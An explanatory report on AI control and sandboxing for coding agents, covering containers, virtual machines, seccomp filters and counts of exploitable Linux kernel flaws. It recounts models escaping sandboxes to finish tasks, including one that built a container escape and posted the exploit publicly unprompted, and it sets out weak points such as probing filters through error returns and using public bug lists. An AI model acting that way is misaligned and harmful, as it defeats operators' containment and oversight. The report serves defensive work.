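# How much attack surface reduction AI control needs against a capable code-writing model

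## What must a sandbox for model-written code hold back?

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running untrusted programs. Web browsers run pages in sandboxes, and cloud companies use them to keep one customer's code away from another's. AI companies now use them for coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading files, writing programs and running them. The machine that runs the sandbox is called the host. Engineers can strengthen a sandbox through attack surface reduction, which means limiting how much of the host's code the program inside can interact with.

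### The agent starts with code execution

In an ordinary break-in, much of the work is getting the attacker's code to run on the target. A coding agent can already run code, because that is its job. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, describes agents that read repositories, call tools and run shell commands with limited human oversight. Anthropic, which makes one such agent, Claude Code, concedes in *How we contain Claude across products* that a coding agent without access to files, a shell and the network is of limited use. The operator therefore gives the agent access that an intruder would have to steal, which leaves only the question of whether the code can get out of the sandbox.

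Claude Code's first safeguard was asking a person to approve each step, but it quickly became less effective, and users approved roughly 93% of requests. Anthropic later built an automated checker that catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. Both methods rely on judging what the agent is trying to do. Because that judgment can fail, a sandbox has to limit what the agent can do regardless of its intent.

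*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal to place outside assessors inside AI companies, treats sandboxing as a backstop and finds that companies apply it unevenly. OpenAI requires isolation for workloads that run model-generated code, while Anthropic reports that it sandboxes only some of its internal agents. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) states that operators must always treat the code an agent runs as untrusted.

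### The control assumption

AI control assumes that a model may be working against its operators, and that no test before deployment has ruled this out. A safeguard counts only if it would still hold if the model were doing so.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* refers to measures "robust to intentional subversion by AI systems". The same reasoning applies wherever the model's hostility comes from. *AI Integrity* (2026) applies it to a model in which somebody has planted a secret loyalty, and lists sandboxing among the techniques for using such a model anyway.

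None of this depends on present models being hostile. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international statement by AI researchers, concluded in August 2026 that evidence of control-undermining abilities was growing, but that they were still too weak for humans to lose control of AI. A model needs much less ability to leave a sandbox, though, because it only has to find a usable route out of one machine.

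What makes a sandbox good depends on what we assume about the agent. An agent that causes accidents might delete the wrong directory, or read a password file because the task seemed to call for it. Mistakes like these are of familiar kinds, and restrictions aimed at those kinds stop most of them. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (shayon.dev, 2026), an engineer's guide, describes the sandboxes on developers' laptops this way. It treats the agent as mostly helpful and occasionally careless, so limits on file and network access are enough, even though a determined attacker might get around them.

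The Linux kernel and many sandboxes have public source code, so an agent searching for a way out can read it for mistakes. If an attempt fails and nobody notices, the agent can try again. How often agents blunder in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to the risk, which depends on the weakest point in everything the agent can touch. Anthropic's figures on prompt injection, where an outsider hides instructions in what a model reads, give some idea of how much retrying helps an attacker. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures. The model was the target of those attacks, not the attacker, but single-attempt figures also understate the risk to a sandbox from a model that keeps trying.

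Anthropic says that its models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task, with no sign of ill will. It also says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes a test in which a simulated user asked a model to escape its container and send a message. The model worked out a multi-step exploit by itself and gained broad internet access from a system that was supposed to reach only a handful of services. It then posted details of the exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. The Coalition advises planning for an agent as one would for an insider, someone who already has access and the skill to use it. The model's motive hardly matters for sandbox design, because an eager model and a hostile one would exploit the same weaknesses.

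### One file request, followed down

Suppose the agent writes a short script that opens a file called data.csv. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls access to the disk and runs with full power over the machine. To open the file, the script must make a system call, which is a request from a program to the kernel. The script puts the number for "open", the file's path and a few options where the kernel will look for them, then executes a processor instruction that passes control to the kernel. The kernel follows the path directory by directory, checks whether the program may read the file, calls the code for the filesystem that holds it, and returns a small number that the script can use to refer to the open file.

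Linux offers roughly 340 system calls, by shayon.dev's count, with tens of millions of lines of C behind them. When a script requests a file, the kernel works at every step on values the script chose. If the kernel mishandles one of those values, the script may be able to get the kernel to do something it should have refused.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, a comparison of five products, draw the route from the script to the host as four layers:

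- the guest program, here the agent's script;
- the guest kernel, which answers the script's system calls;
- the mediator, the host software that connects the sandbox to the host;
- the host kernel.

The products differ in what fills the middle two layers.

In a container, the guest kernel is the host kernel. A container is a group of processes to which the host kernel gives a restricted view, with its own file tree, process numbers and network addresses. The search for data.csv starts from the container's root directory, so the script can't see the host's other files. But the host kernel performs the search, with the same code it uses for every other program on the machine. The mediator, a container runtime such as runc, sets up the view before the script starts and takes no part in the file request. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov queried the kernel version in a container-based product, it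 matched the host's exactly.

Container software usually filters system calls, but loosely. The standard filters generally block only obscure or administrative calls and leave a container free to open files and use the network, according to *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (2024), from the developers of gVisor, a sandbox that gives the program a substitute kernel. One consequence is that containers don't stop Copy Fail or Dirty Frag, two Linux kernel flaws that InfoQ (2026) reported on in May. The kernel keeps a single cache of file contents for the whole host, so a write to it from one container affects every other customer or workload on that machine.

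A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, called the guest kernel, and memory that the real processor keeps separate from the host's. The script's request now goes to the guest kernel, which looks up data.csv in its own filesystem and may be able to complete the request there. If it needs data that isn't yet in its memory, it requests a block from its disk. A host program called the virtual machine monitor, such as QEMU or Firecracker, emulates that disk. The disk request interrupts the guest and passes control to KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines using the processor's hardware support. KVM notifies the monitor, which reads the block from an ordinary file on the host. The host kernel receives only a request to read some bytes from a file the monitor already had open, without the name data.csv or the options the script picked.

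The script still has some influence on the host, since it determines which blocks the guest requests. gVisor's *Security Model* says that both virtual machines and gVisor remove a program's direct contact with the host but leave some indirect contact.

A model could take full control of a virtual machine's guest kernel and still be confined to the machine. Anthropic planned for such a takeover in Claude Cowork, a desktop product that runs the agent's code in a virtual machine. Two of its six main isolation mechanisms lie outside the guest kernel and would keep working even if the agent gained full control inside the machine.

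The four-layer picture overstates the isolation virtual machines provide in one respect. KVM is host kernel code and receives the guest's interruptions before the monitor does, although Andronchik and Lokhmakov say that any escape to the host kernel must pass through the mediator. gVisor's developers, who have a rival design to defend, note that device emulation inside the host kernel can be more complex than a simple system call and that flaws in it carry the same risks.

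A sandbox escape means gaining access to the host, or to another tenant, from inside the sandbox, but definitions differ in detail. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* counts an escape only when an attacker can run arbitrary code on the host machine, and says that an exploit against gVisor's substitute kernel is not enough by itself. *From Hypervisor to Container*, a survey of cloud security by Baviskar, Sanoj R and Nath (2026), lists a break from the guest into the virtual machine monitor as one kind of escape. Taking over the mediator can therefore be recorded as an escape for one technology and as a lesser bug for another, and anyone comparing the two records has to correct for this.

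### Exposed code, reachable flaws, exploitable flaws

gVisor's developers define the attack surface as all the interactions that a malicious application can have with the rest of the system. In terms of code, it is everything that untrusted input can reach across a boundary. For the script in a container, that includes the kernel's path lookup, its permission checks and its filesystem code. It leaves out a good deal of the kernel's tens of millions of lines, many of which are drivers for hardware that the machine does not have.

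There are three ways to measure this surface: by the amount of code exposed, by the number of reachable flaws (mistakes in code that the sandboxed program can cause to run), or by the number of exploitable flaws (those an attacker can use to gain control of something). People often count system calls or lines of code, which measures only the first, and then talk as if they had counted weaknesses. Many reachable flaws only crash a program or return a wrong answer, and others would be useful to an attacker if a second defence did not block them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov separate reachability from exploitability in their own tests. They call a kernel feature reachable if the kernel passed the request on to the code responsible, whether or not an attack would then succeed.

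A simple product shows how the quantities relate. If *N* is the number of exposed lines, *d* the number of flaws per line and *e* the share of those flaws that an attacker can exploit, then

exploitable flaws = *N* × *d* × *e*.

Attack surface reduction lowers *N*, but whether the product falls in proportion depends on which lines are removed. Removing a rarely used and badly tested feature may eliminate far more than its share of flaws, while removing a hundred simple calls that nobody has ever attacked may change almost nothing. Andronchik and Lokhmakov acknowledge the same limit in their own measurements, which bound the code an attacker can reach but not the number of bugs in it.

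Nobody can get *d* and *e* directly from the public record either. People usually substitute the number of CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), but that number is a poor guide for Linux. According to the Linux kernel documentation, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and this is often not evident when the bug is fixed, so the kernel's CVE team assigns a number to any bugfix it identifies. The total therefore includes many flaws that no sandboxed program can reach and many that no one could exploit. Sorting them takes separate work, so a triage of 481 kernel CVEs published by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, rates reachability separately from severity.

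The catalogue also errs in the other direction, because it omits flaws that nobody has reported. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone exploits it. Skilled people can find zero-days to a deadline. Rashidi reports that Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that pays for working attacks on well-known products, paid \$1,298,250 for 47 of them, or about \$27,600 each. The contest covered far more than sandboxes, so this average is not the price of a sandbox escape. But the results do mean that a fully patched machine with no open CVEs may still have exploitable flaws.

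### Where each technology puts the boundary

Under seccomp, a Linux feature, the program still calls the host kernel directly but can make only the system calls on a permitted list. gVisor instead handles the program's system calls in a substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary process on the host and makes a much smaller set of calls to the host kernel. A microVM, a virtual machine with very few emulated devices, isolates the program at the hardware level. The program has its own Linux kernel, and only KVM and the virtual machine monitor are exposed on the host.

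Shayon.dev ranks the three in that order, from weakest to strongest. The ranking is plausible, but it is based on the designs, not on measurements of how much safer each step is. gVisor's developers dispute part of it, warning that virtualization hardware does not by itself make a system more or less secure.

For AI control, ranking barriers by strength is less useful than knowing how much stronger one is than another. If a host has twenty exploitable flaws within the agent's reach and a barrier removes eighteen of them, an agent that can find either of the remaining two still gets out, perhaps a few days later. An operator needs to know how large the reduction must be before a capable model, with the time and computing power available to it, finds no way out.

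## How many exploitable flaws does the Linux kernel contain?

The amount of attack surface reduction needed depends first on how many flaws in the Linux kernel an ordinary program can exploit. Nobody has a full count. The public catalogue of flaws gains thousands of kernel entries a year, but most of them wouldn't help an agent escape. The best evidence is a search that OpenAI ran in October 2026, which found 948 separate ways for an ordinary user to take full control of the kernel. More than nine in ten were still unfixed when the search ended.

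### What the CVE count measures

Before 2024, the kernel received a few hundred CVEs in a typical year. Outside researchers and the companies that package Linux requested most of them, usually for bugs that someone had already judged to be security problems. In February 2024 the kernel project became a CVE numbering authority, which lets it issue CVEs for its own software. Its team began assigning one to almost every bug fix in the supported releases, and the total for 2024 came to more than 3,000. The increase came from this change in practice rather than from worse code, since nobody has to argue that a bug is dangerous before it gets a CVE anymore.

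The total has stayed high since. AKAOMA's *linux CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics*, a third-party tracker, shows 3,158 Linux CVEs in the twelve months to May 8, 2026, more than a quarter of all Linux CVEs since 1995. Of these, 437 came in the last 30 days, or about 15 a day. By July the rate was about 21 a day.

The number of CVEs fixed per kernel release has also climbed. A new version comes out every nine or ten weeks, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases, tracks the count for each. *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026) reports that his counts averaged about 500 per version across the 6.x series. They passed 1,000 with version 7.0, reached 1,500 with 7.2 and were near 2,000 on September 1, 2026.

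This later rise is more likely due to developers finding and fixing more bugs, many with the help of language models, than to the 2024 change of practice. The kernel could be getting safer, or developers could be adding bugs as fast as they fix them. In *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*, a thread on the FreeBSD forums, one contributor points out that the fixes may be introducing new bugs. Another would leave loadable device drivers out of any count of kernel code, which is sensible for a sandbox.

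Severity scores don't sort the entries much better. The usual system, CVSS, combines eight ratings, such as whether an attacker needs an account on the machine and whether a successful attack exposes data. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for kernel.org as of 05/14/2026* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, compares the agency's ratings with the kernel project's for 40 CVEs. The two agreed on 274 of the 320 ratings, or 85.6%. But 22 of the 40 CVEs had at least one disagreement, and NIST chose the milder value in every disagreement. Eleven times, the kernel project rated a flaw as open to attack over a network while NIST thought the attacker would need local access.

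Those corrections offer little reassurance here, because a coding agent starts with local access. "Local" in CVSS covers any program on the machine, and CVSS has no rating for whether a program in a container or behind a system call filter could still reach the flaw.

The scores also bunch together. Copy Fail, the flaw that containers don't stop, scored 7.8 out of 10, and so did 19 of the 40 CVEs in the comparison on NIST's ratings. An administrator with only that list would have had no reason to pick out a flaw like Copy Fail.

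### Sorting 481 CVEs for \$192

The Openwall triage, *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Alsawaf, 2026), was an attempt to do the sorting properly. Sultan Alsawaf, who works on the kernel team at CIQ, a company that packages Linux, ran all 481 kernel CVEs published in the first three weeks of July through a series of Anthropic's Claude models. Cheaper models filtered out the easy cases, leaving fewer for the expensive models to analyze.

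| What the models did | CVEs left |
|---|---|
| Starting set | 481 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 screened the catalogue data, with Haiku 4.5 double-checking | 267 |
| Sonnet read the code change that fixed each flaw and rated its impact | 63 |
| Opus 4.8 studied the source code to judge whether an attacker could exploit the flaw | 27 |
| Opus tried to refute each remaining finding, then ranked what survived | 9 |

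Most of the dismissals are easy to understand. Many flaws were in drivers for particular graphics, audio or Bluetooth hardware. Others affected only processors that servers rarely use, needed administrator rights to trigger, or could only crash the machine or print a false warning.

Alsawaf put four of the nine survivors in the most serious group:

- a flaw in the driver for a network card from about 2009, open to attack from the same local network;
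- a flaw that lets a malicious file server attack machines that read from it;
- a flaw in KVM's support for AMD memory encryption, which only a host program managing a virtual machine can use;
- another flaw in that support, which lets a guest write into the host kernel's memory and could give it full control of the host.

None of them is a general way to escape from an ordinary container to the host. The last one crosses the boundary that virtual machines rely on, but only on hosts that use AMD's SEV-SNP encryption feature.

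The other five are serious where an administrator has enabled a certain service or build option. One of them matters to some sandboxes because it is in the client for 9p, a protocol that virtual machines and some container setups use to share files with the host. Where such a share is mounted, any ordinary user can reach the flaw, which could give them full control of the kernel they are running on.

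The full triage cost about \$192, or 40 cents per CVE. This excludes the time spent turning the results into a public post, and some deeper checks done afterwards. In one of those checks, the models looked for a way an attacker could combine several of the lesser flaws to gain full control. They found no combination that worked, though they rated one pairing as plausible but unconfirmed.

Fewer than 2% of the CVEs remained after triage. The triage was meant to help administrators decide what to patch urgently, so this figure isn't the share of kernel bugs that are exploitable. It excluded some flaws because a fix already existed. For example, Alsawaf's report sets aside a memory error in KVM as "already fixed upstream", though it calls the error real, with "escalation potential". Hosts that haven't installed the fix still have the flaw. The triage also excluded flaws that affect only very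 recent kernels.

The checking also put more effort into catching harmless flaws rated as dangerous than dangerous flaws dismissed early. Alsawaf says that one pass by a model is unreliable, and cites two flaws that the models first rated as possible routes to full control and later found harmless. The final pass was built to catch that kind of mistake, but 214 of the 481 flaws were dismissed on catalogue data alone.

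The count depends on the models that judge exploitability. Ordinary programs can reach two memory errors in networking code on systems with default settings. These errors missed the final nine only because the models found no way to turn them into full control, and a better model might find one.

### What fuzzing finds

A CVE triage can only sort flaws that somebody has already found. For about a decade, much of that work has been done automatically by fuzzers, programs that feed generated inputs to other software and watch for failures. The leading fuzzer for the Linux kernel is syzkaller, an open-source tool from Google.

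The kernel's first check rejects nearly all system calls made from random bytes. Syzkaller therefore works from written descriptions of which arguments each call takes, what type they are, and which calls produce values that others need. For example, the descriptions specify that opening a file returns a number that is required to read the file, so Syzkaller can put the two calls in the right order.

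Each test is a short program made of such calls, which syzkaller runs in a virtual machine. The kernel in that machine has extra instructions that record which parts of its code run. Syzkaller is "coverage-guided", meaning that if a test reaches code no earlier test reached, syzkaller keeps it and creates variations, for example by changing an argument or adding a call. Over millions of tests, the saved programs reach deeper into the kernel, even though syzkaller has no information about what the code is for.

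The test kernel also contains checkers called sanitizers. Without them, the kernel may write a few bytes past the end of a block of memory and show no visible effect for hours. A sanitizer detects the bad write immediately and stops the kernel with a report of where it occurred.

Google has run syzkaller continuously since 2017 through a public service called syzbot. Syzbot builds fresh kernels, fuzzes them, groups similar crashes, tries to find a short program that reproduces each one, and emails the developers responsible. By 2025 its dashboard for the main kernel listed more than 5,000 fixed bugs and over 1,000 open ones. Many of the open bugs are harmless, but the list is public, so anyone looking for a way to escape a container, including a model, could start there.

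Fuzzing misses several kinds of flaw that an adversary can find by reading the source code and understanding what it is supposed to do. A fuzzer recognises a flaw only by its symptom. If the kernel skips a permission check and grants access to a file it should have refused, no memory is corrupted and nothing crashes, so the sanitizers report nothing. Flaws that alter the kernel's cached copy of a file, as Copy Fail does, can go undetected for the same reason. Fuzzers are also bad at finding flaws that require a long series of steps in the right order, or two events within a tiny window of time, and they rarely exercise features that nobody has written descriptions for.

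### OpenAI's October search

In October 2026 OpenAI had language models do that reading. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which OpenAI published on November 4, reports that a single run validated 948 local privilege escalation flaws, which let an ordinary program gain full control of the kernel it runs on. The run used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, which OpenAI released to approved customers on November 5.

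*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes how several groups of agents divided the work. Scout agents picked out promising parts of the kernel's source code, and analyst agents read those parts for suspicious logic. Triage agents tried to trigger each suspected flaw in isolated virtual machines. Other agents then tried to use the confirmed flaws to gain full control, and drafted patches for people to review.

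Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US\$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents started with 2,308 possible flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them. They built 1,169 working exploits, which covered 948 distinct flaws after OpenAI accounted for variants and shared fixes. They also produced 291 demonstrations of information leaks, which can help an attacker but don't give control by themselves. More than half of the reproduced flaws led to full control. In Alsawaf's triage, under 2% looked serious, but that sample included every kind of bug fix, while OpenAI's scouts had looked specifically for code worth attacking.

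The attacker in these tests started as an ordinary user. Each virtual machine ran a standard Linux distribution with its protections on, and OpenAI hadn't weakened anything to help the model. Leong names two of these protections. KASLR places the kernel at a random position in memory, so an attacker doesn't know where it is. SMEP, a processor feature, stops the kernel from running code from an ordinary program's memory. The 948 exploits worked despite such defences.

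The search cost \$1.21 million in API credits, or \$1,279 per exploitable flaw (rounded to \$1,280 in Kovacs, 2026, *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*). This covers discovery, validation, exploitation and patch-writing, but not the salaries of the people who built the system and reviewed its output. A model trying to escape needs only one flaw, so the average cost is more relevant than the total, although a search for a single flaw can't spread its early scouting costs over hundreds of finds.

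#### What the stronger model added

OpenAI had run a similar search in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which found 166 distinct flaws for \$513,690, about \$3,100 each. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that both models used the same research harness, the software that organises the agents' work. The October run cost more than twice as much, but if July's results had grown in proportion to the budget, GPT-5.6 Sol would have found about 390 flaws for the same money, well short of 948.

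The newer model also had a harder target, since kernel developers had spent three more months fixing flaws. Kernel flaws tend to last for years, so most of the 948 were probably there in July, but the earlier model missed them or couldn't exploit them. The share of flaws that an attacker can exploit, *e* in the earlier formula, depends on the attacker as well as on the code. Part of the gain may have come from new methods. In a sample of the exploits, OpenAI found at least ten techniques that the outside experts it consulted had never seen.

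Any estimate of the kernel's exploitable flaws therefore goes out of date quickly, even if the code doesn't change. An operator who took July's figure of 166 as the total would have been off by a factor of nearly six within three months.

#### How many have fixes

OpenAI generated patches for all 948 flaws, but a patch protects nobody until the kernel's maintainers accept it and operators install the new version. According to Radar Digital, at the end of the ten days of execution and analysis, the kernel had fixes for 61 of the flaws. Another 43 had patches in preparation, and people were discussing 299 in public, nearly a third of the total. Several headlines, such as *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026), could therefore mislead readers by suggesting that OpenAI repaired what it found.

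Those groups may overlap, so at least 545 flaws had no fix, no patch on the way and no public discussion.

Human review limits how quickly these flaws can be reported and fixed. Human researchers checked the findings before reporting them to the maintainers, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), which cites an Axios article. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI had passed on 304 critical findings with suggested fixes. The maintainers then have to read each patch and make sure it doesn't break anything else.

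The 299 flaws under public discussion may be the most dangerous in the short run, because an agent that can read the discussion can skip most of the search. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a similar case in October, when six Linux flaws became public, one of them with a working exploit and no fix yet in the kernel. Until that fix arrived, keeping a host fully up to date did not protect it from the exploit.

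#### Whether any would work from a sandbox

All 948 results are for exploits run by a user with an ordinary login. The tests ran in virtual machines only to contain the experiment, and an exploit succeeded when it controlled the guest kernel. The tests did not cover escaping to the host, and the published accounts describe no attempt from inside a container or behind a system call filter.

A user with an ordinary login can reach more of the kernel than a program in a typical container can. Many distributions let any user create a user namespace, a private environment in which the user has administrator powers over things like network settings and can therefore reach networking code that is otherwise off limits. One of the flaws in Alsawaf's triage requires a user namespace. Standard container filters usually block creating one, so an agent in a container usually couldn't exploit such a flaw,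 even though it would count among the 948.

It is therefore unknown how many of the 948 flaws would remain exploitable from inside a container. At least one very likely would, because a container's ordinary file, memory and network requests go to the same kernel code as a logged-in user's. For none to remain exploitable, all 948 would have to lie outside that code.

### Flaws that work from inside a container

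Google's kernelCTF programme provides more direct evidence, though on far fewer flaws. Google runs servers with specified versions of the kernel, gives each contestant an unprivileged account inside a restricted environment, and pays anyone who breaks out and reads a secret file. Winning requires a working exploit against a current, well-defended kernel.

Nebula Security's *IonStack part II* (2026) describes one recent winner, GhostLock, a memory-safety flaw in which the kernel keeps using a piece of memory after freeing it. Any ordinary program could trigger it without special settings. Nebula's exploit gained full control and escaped from a container, and it succeeded 97% of the time. Google paid \$92,337 for it. Nebula published the details in July 2026 along with the patch.

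That is 72 times what OpenAI spent per flaw, but the two figures measure different things. Google set its reward high enough to attract skilled people, and the exploit had to run reliably against a target that Google chose. OpenAI's figure is the computing cost per flaw, and no one tested those flaws from inside a container. Even so, rewards of this size date from when a good kernel exploit took an expert weeks or months. Many ordinary agent projects can afford computing at around \$1,300 a flaw.

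The programme's record also shows that flaws are spread unevenly. In 2023 Google reviewed the 42 exploits it had received under kernelCTF's predecessor. About 60% attacked io_uring, a fairly new part of the kernel that lets programs submit file and network operations in batches. Google had paid around \$1 million for io_uring exploits, and responded by switching the feature off on its production servers and restricting it elsewhere. Io_uring is a tiny part of the kernel's code, so removing a small part of *N* took away more than half of the routes this group of attackers had been using.

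Contestants look where they expect to win, and a run of successes draws more of them to the same place. The 60% reflects where people found flaws, so it may overstate how concentrated the flaws were in io_uring. If io_uring had been disabled, attackers would have looked elsewhere.

### How long flaws last

GhostLock had been in every major Linux distribution since 2011. Syzbot ran for nine of those fifteen years, and the source code was public throughout.

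Its age is unusual but not extraordinary. Kees Cook, a kernel developer who specialises in hardening, found in 2016 that security flaws had stayed in the kernel for about five years on average before being fixed. Alsawaf's nine surviving flaws allow a rough check on whether this has changed, because the triage lists the kernel version that introduced each one. Based on those versions' release dates, the flaws were between one and fifteen years old in July 2026, with a mean of a little over five years and a median of just under four. The sample is tiny, and it leans towards older flaws because the triage set aside those that affected only recent kernels. Still, it doesn't suggest that a decade of fuzzing has made dangerous flaws short-lived.

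Other software seems to contain similarly old flaws. Anthropic reports that many of the flaws found by its Claude Mythos Preview model were ten or twenty years old. The oldest at the time of writing was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The model also built privilege escalation exploits for Linux on its own.

Because bugs remain in the kernel for so long, running an older, well-tried version offers limited protection. It avoids the newest bugs but keeps the old ones, which by these figures are the majority.

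### The remaining stock

The count of 948 is a lower bound, because it comes from one ten-day search by one model and includes only the flaws that the model could fully exploit. Another 776 flaws were reproducible but did not yield a distinct route to full control, and a more capable model might be able to exploit some of them.

How far above the floor the real number lies is harder to say. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, let them go, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two independent searches find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

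total ≈ (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m*.

If another laboratory searched the same kernel and found 600 exploitable flaws, 400 of them among the 948 on OpenAI's list, the estimated total would be 948 × 600 / 400, or about 1,420. If only 100 were on the list, the estimate would be nearly 5,700. This method usually underestimates the total, because flaws that are easy for one searcher to find tend to be easy for others to find.

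Nobody has published such a comparison. The closest available data are the 299 flaws under public discussion, but they are unsuitable because some of the discussion may have started with OpenAI's own reports, and there is no matching count of the exploitable flaws that other people found and OpenAI missed. The two OpenAI runs would be better if the company said how many of the flaws found in July were found again in October, although developers had fixed some in between and two models from one company are hardly independent.

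Patching the known flaws won't rid the kernel of exploitable flaws, because developers keep adding code that contains new ones. In a steady state, the number of flaws present equals the number that arrive each year multiplied by the average number of years each one lasts. With at least 948 present and an average life of about five years, at least 190 exploitable flaws would be arriving each year, or one every two days. This rough estimate assumes that the rate has been stable and that undiscovered flaws last about as long as discovered ones.

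By the same calculation, if defenders used these models to find flaws faster and cut their average life from five years to six months, and new flaws kept arriving at the same rate, the stock would fall from 948 to about 95. That would be an enormous improvement by the standards of kernel security, but an agent with an ordinary login and a model as good as GPT-6 Cyber would still have about 95 ways to take over the host at any given moment.

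## How far does seccomp filtering shrink the reachable kernel?

Seccomp is the easiest to deploy of the three ways to keep an agent away from kernel flaws, because it needs no second kernel and most container software already enables it. But it leaves many kernel flaws within reach. In the best-documented study, filters tailored to individual containers blocked about half of the known flaws examined, and a coding agent needs a looser filter than most of those containers did.

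### How a filter decides

Seccomp originally restricted a program to four system calls, too few for almost any real software. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (Jia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) explains that since Linux 3.5 a program has been able to supply its own filter instead. The filter is a program of at most 4,096 instructions, written in BPF, a restricted language that engineers first used to sort network packets.

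Container software loads the filter into the kernel before starting the untrusted program. The kernel then runs the filter on every system call, before any of the code that would carry out the call. Every process the program starts inherits the filter, and nobody can remove it while the process is alive. A process can add more filters, but the kernel always applies the strictest result, so an agent can't loosen its restrictions this way.

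When the script opens data.csv, the filter receives the number for "open" and the raw arguments. One argument encodes options, such as whether to open the file for writing, and the filter can check it. Another is the memory address where the script stored the path, but the filter can't read the text stored there. The filter can therefore forbid opening files for writing, or opening files at all, but it can't allow data.csv and forbid the password file.

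The kernel's developers set this limit because, if a filter read the path from memory, another part of the script could change the path after the check and before the kernel used it. Older tools for intercepting system calls had this weakness, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*.

When a filter doesn't allow a call outright, the kernel can kill the process, return an error, or hold the call while a supervising program decides. The container software Docker returns a "permission denied" error. This choice matters more for AI control than for ordinary hosting, because an agent that only gets errors can try every call to learn which ones are open. Killing the process would make such probing harder and easy to notice. It would also break legitimate programs, since many test for a feature by trying to use it and switch to something older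 if that fails.

A filter also keeps no record of earlier calls, so it can't allow a call once and refuse it afterwards. Jia and colleagues show this problem in containers, where the runtime, runc, has to install the filter before it uses the exec call to launch the container's own program. The filter must therefore allow exec for as long as the container runs, along with several other sensitive calls that runc makes in its last steps. A filter can't stop two calls from running at the same moment either, and some kernel flaws appear only when they do.

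The kernel documentation states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." It describes seccomp as a tool for sandbox developers to combine with other protections.

### Docker's default list

Docker says that its default filter disables "around 44 system calls out of 300+" and describes it as "moderately protective". The filter refuses any call that isn't on its list of allowed calls. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked version 29.5.2 on May 30, 2026, the list always allowed 361 calls. It allowed another 65 depending on the container's privileges, the kernel version or the type of processor, for a total of 426. Both totals are higher than the roughly 340 calls on any one machine because the same list serves several processor types and includes old 32-bit versions of some calls.

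Much of the blocking is redundant. Linux divides the administrator's powers into separate permissions called capabilities, and a default container lacks most of them. According to Docker's documentation, more than half of the blocked calls it lists already require a capability. Several others are obsolete.

The filter matters most for the few remaining calls, which include those for io_uring, user namespaces, performance tracing and the kernel's store of cryptographic keys. Docker chose these well. It blocked io_uring because of flaws that let programs break out of containers, and about 60% of the exploits that Google reviewed in 2023 targeted io_uring. The three entries on the list that block io_uring may have cut off access to more exploitable flaws than all the others together.

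### Counting flaws instead of calls

A filter written for one program can be much tighter than a default that has to suit many different programs. *Confine*, by Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, presents a tool that writes such filters automatically and tests it on 150 public Docker images, the packages from which containers start. The tool monitors a container for its first 30 seconds to find out which programs it runs. It then analyses those programs and their libraries, lists every system call they could make, and blocks the rest.

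The tool blocked between 100 and 219 of 326 system calls in each container, and at least 145 in about half of them. Docker's default at the time blocked 49. All but four of the containers passed the researchers' checks.

To count the kernel flaws each filter blocks, the researchers collected published flaws and looked up which function each fix had changed. They then traced which system calls lead to that function. A filter blocks the flaw if it blocks all of those calls. By this method, Docker's default filter blocked 25 known flaws, and the tailored filters blocked 51 more.

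The tool blocked 51 flaws in at least one container, but an average of only about 13 per container. Of the 51, 26 are reached through ioctl, a catch-all call for sending commands to devices, and the tool could block ioctl in only one container out of 150. Only seven of the flaws were blocked in more than 130 containers.

With Docker's 25, that makes 38 flaws blocked in an average container, out of the 76 that at least one of these filters blocked. The default filter therefore stopped a third of the 76, and a tailored filter stopped half on average. These shares overstate the filters' effect, because the 76 exclude every flaw in code that all the containers need. If a tailored filter blocked half of OpenAI's 948 flaws, about 470 would remain. The comparison is loose, since the flaws in the study date from 2009 to 2019 and some are less serious, only crashing the machine or leaking information.

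*BEACON* (2025) presents a rival tool and retests Confine's filters against attacks its researchers collected from public documentation. Confine blocked no flaw in more than 44% of the containers. A rival has an incentive to choose cases that make Confine look bad, but this result is a further sign that totals across many containers overstate how much any one container gains.

Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*, report better results for simpler software. They wrote filters for 100 popular programs, 80 of which were common utilities such as ls. The filters blocked an average of 248 of 335 system calls, and at least 236 for every program. They blocked 87 known flaws in total, including 50 that were blocked for every program.

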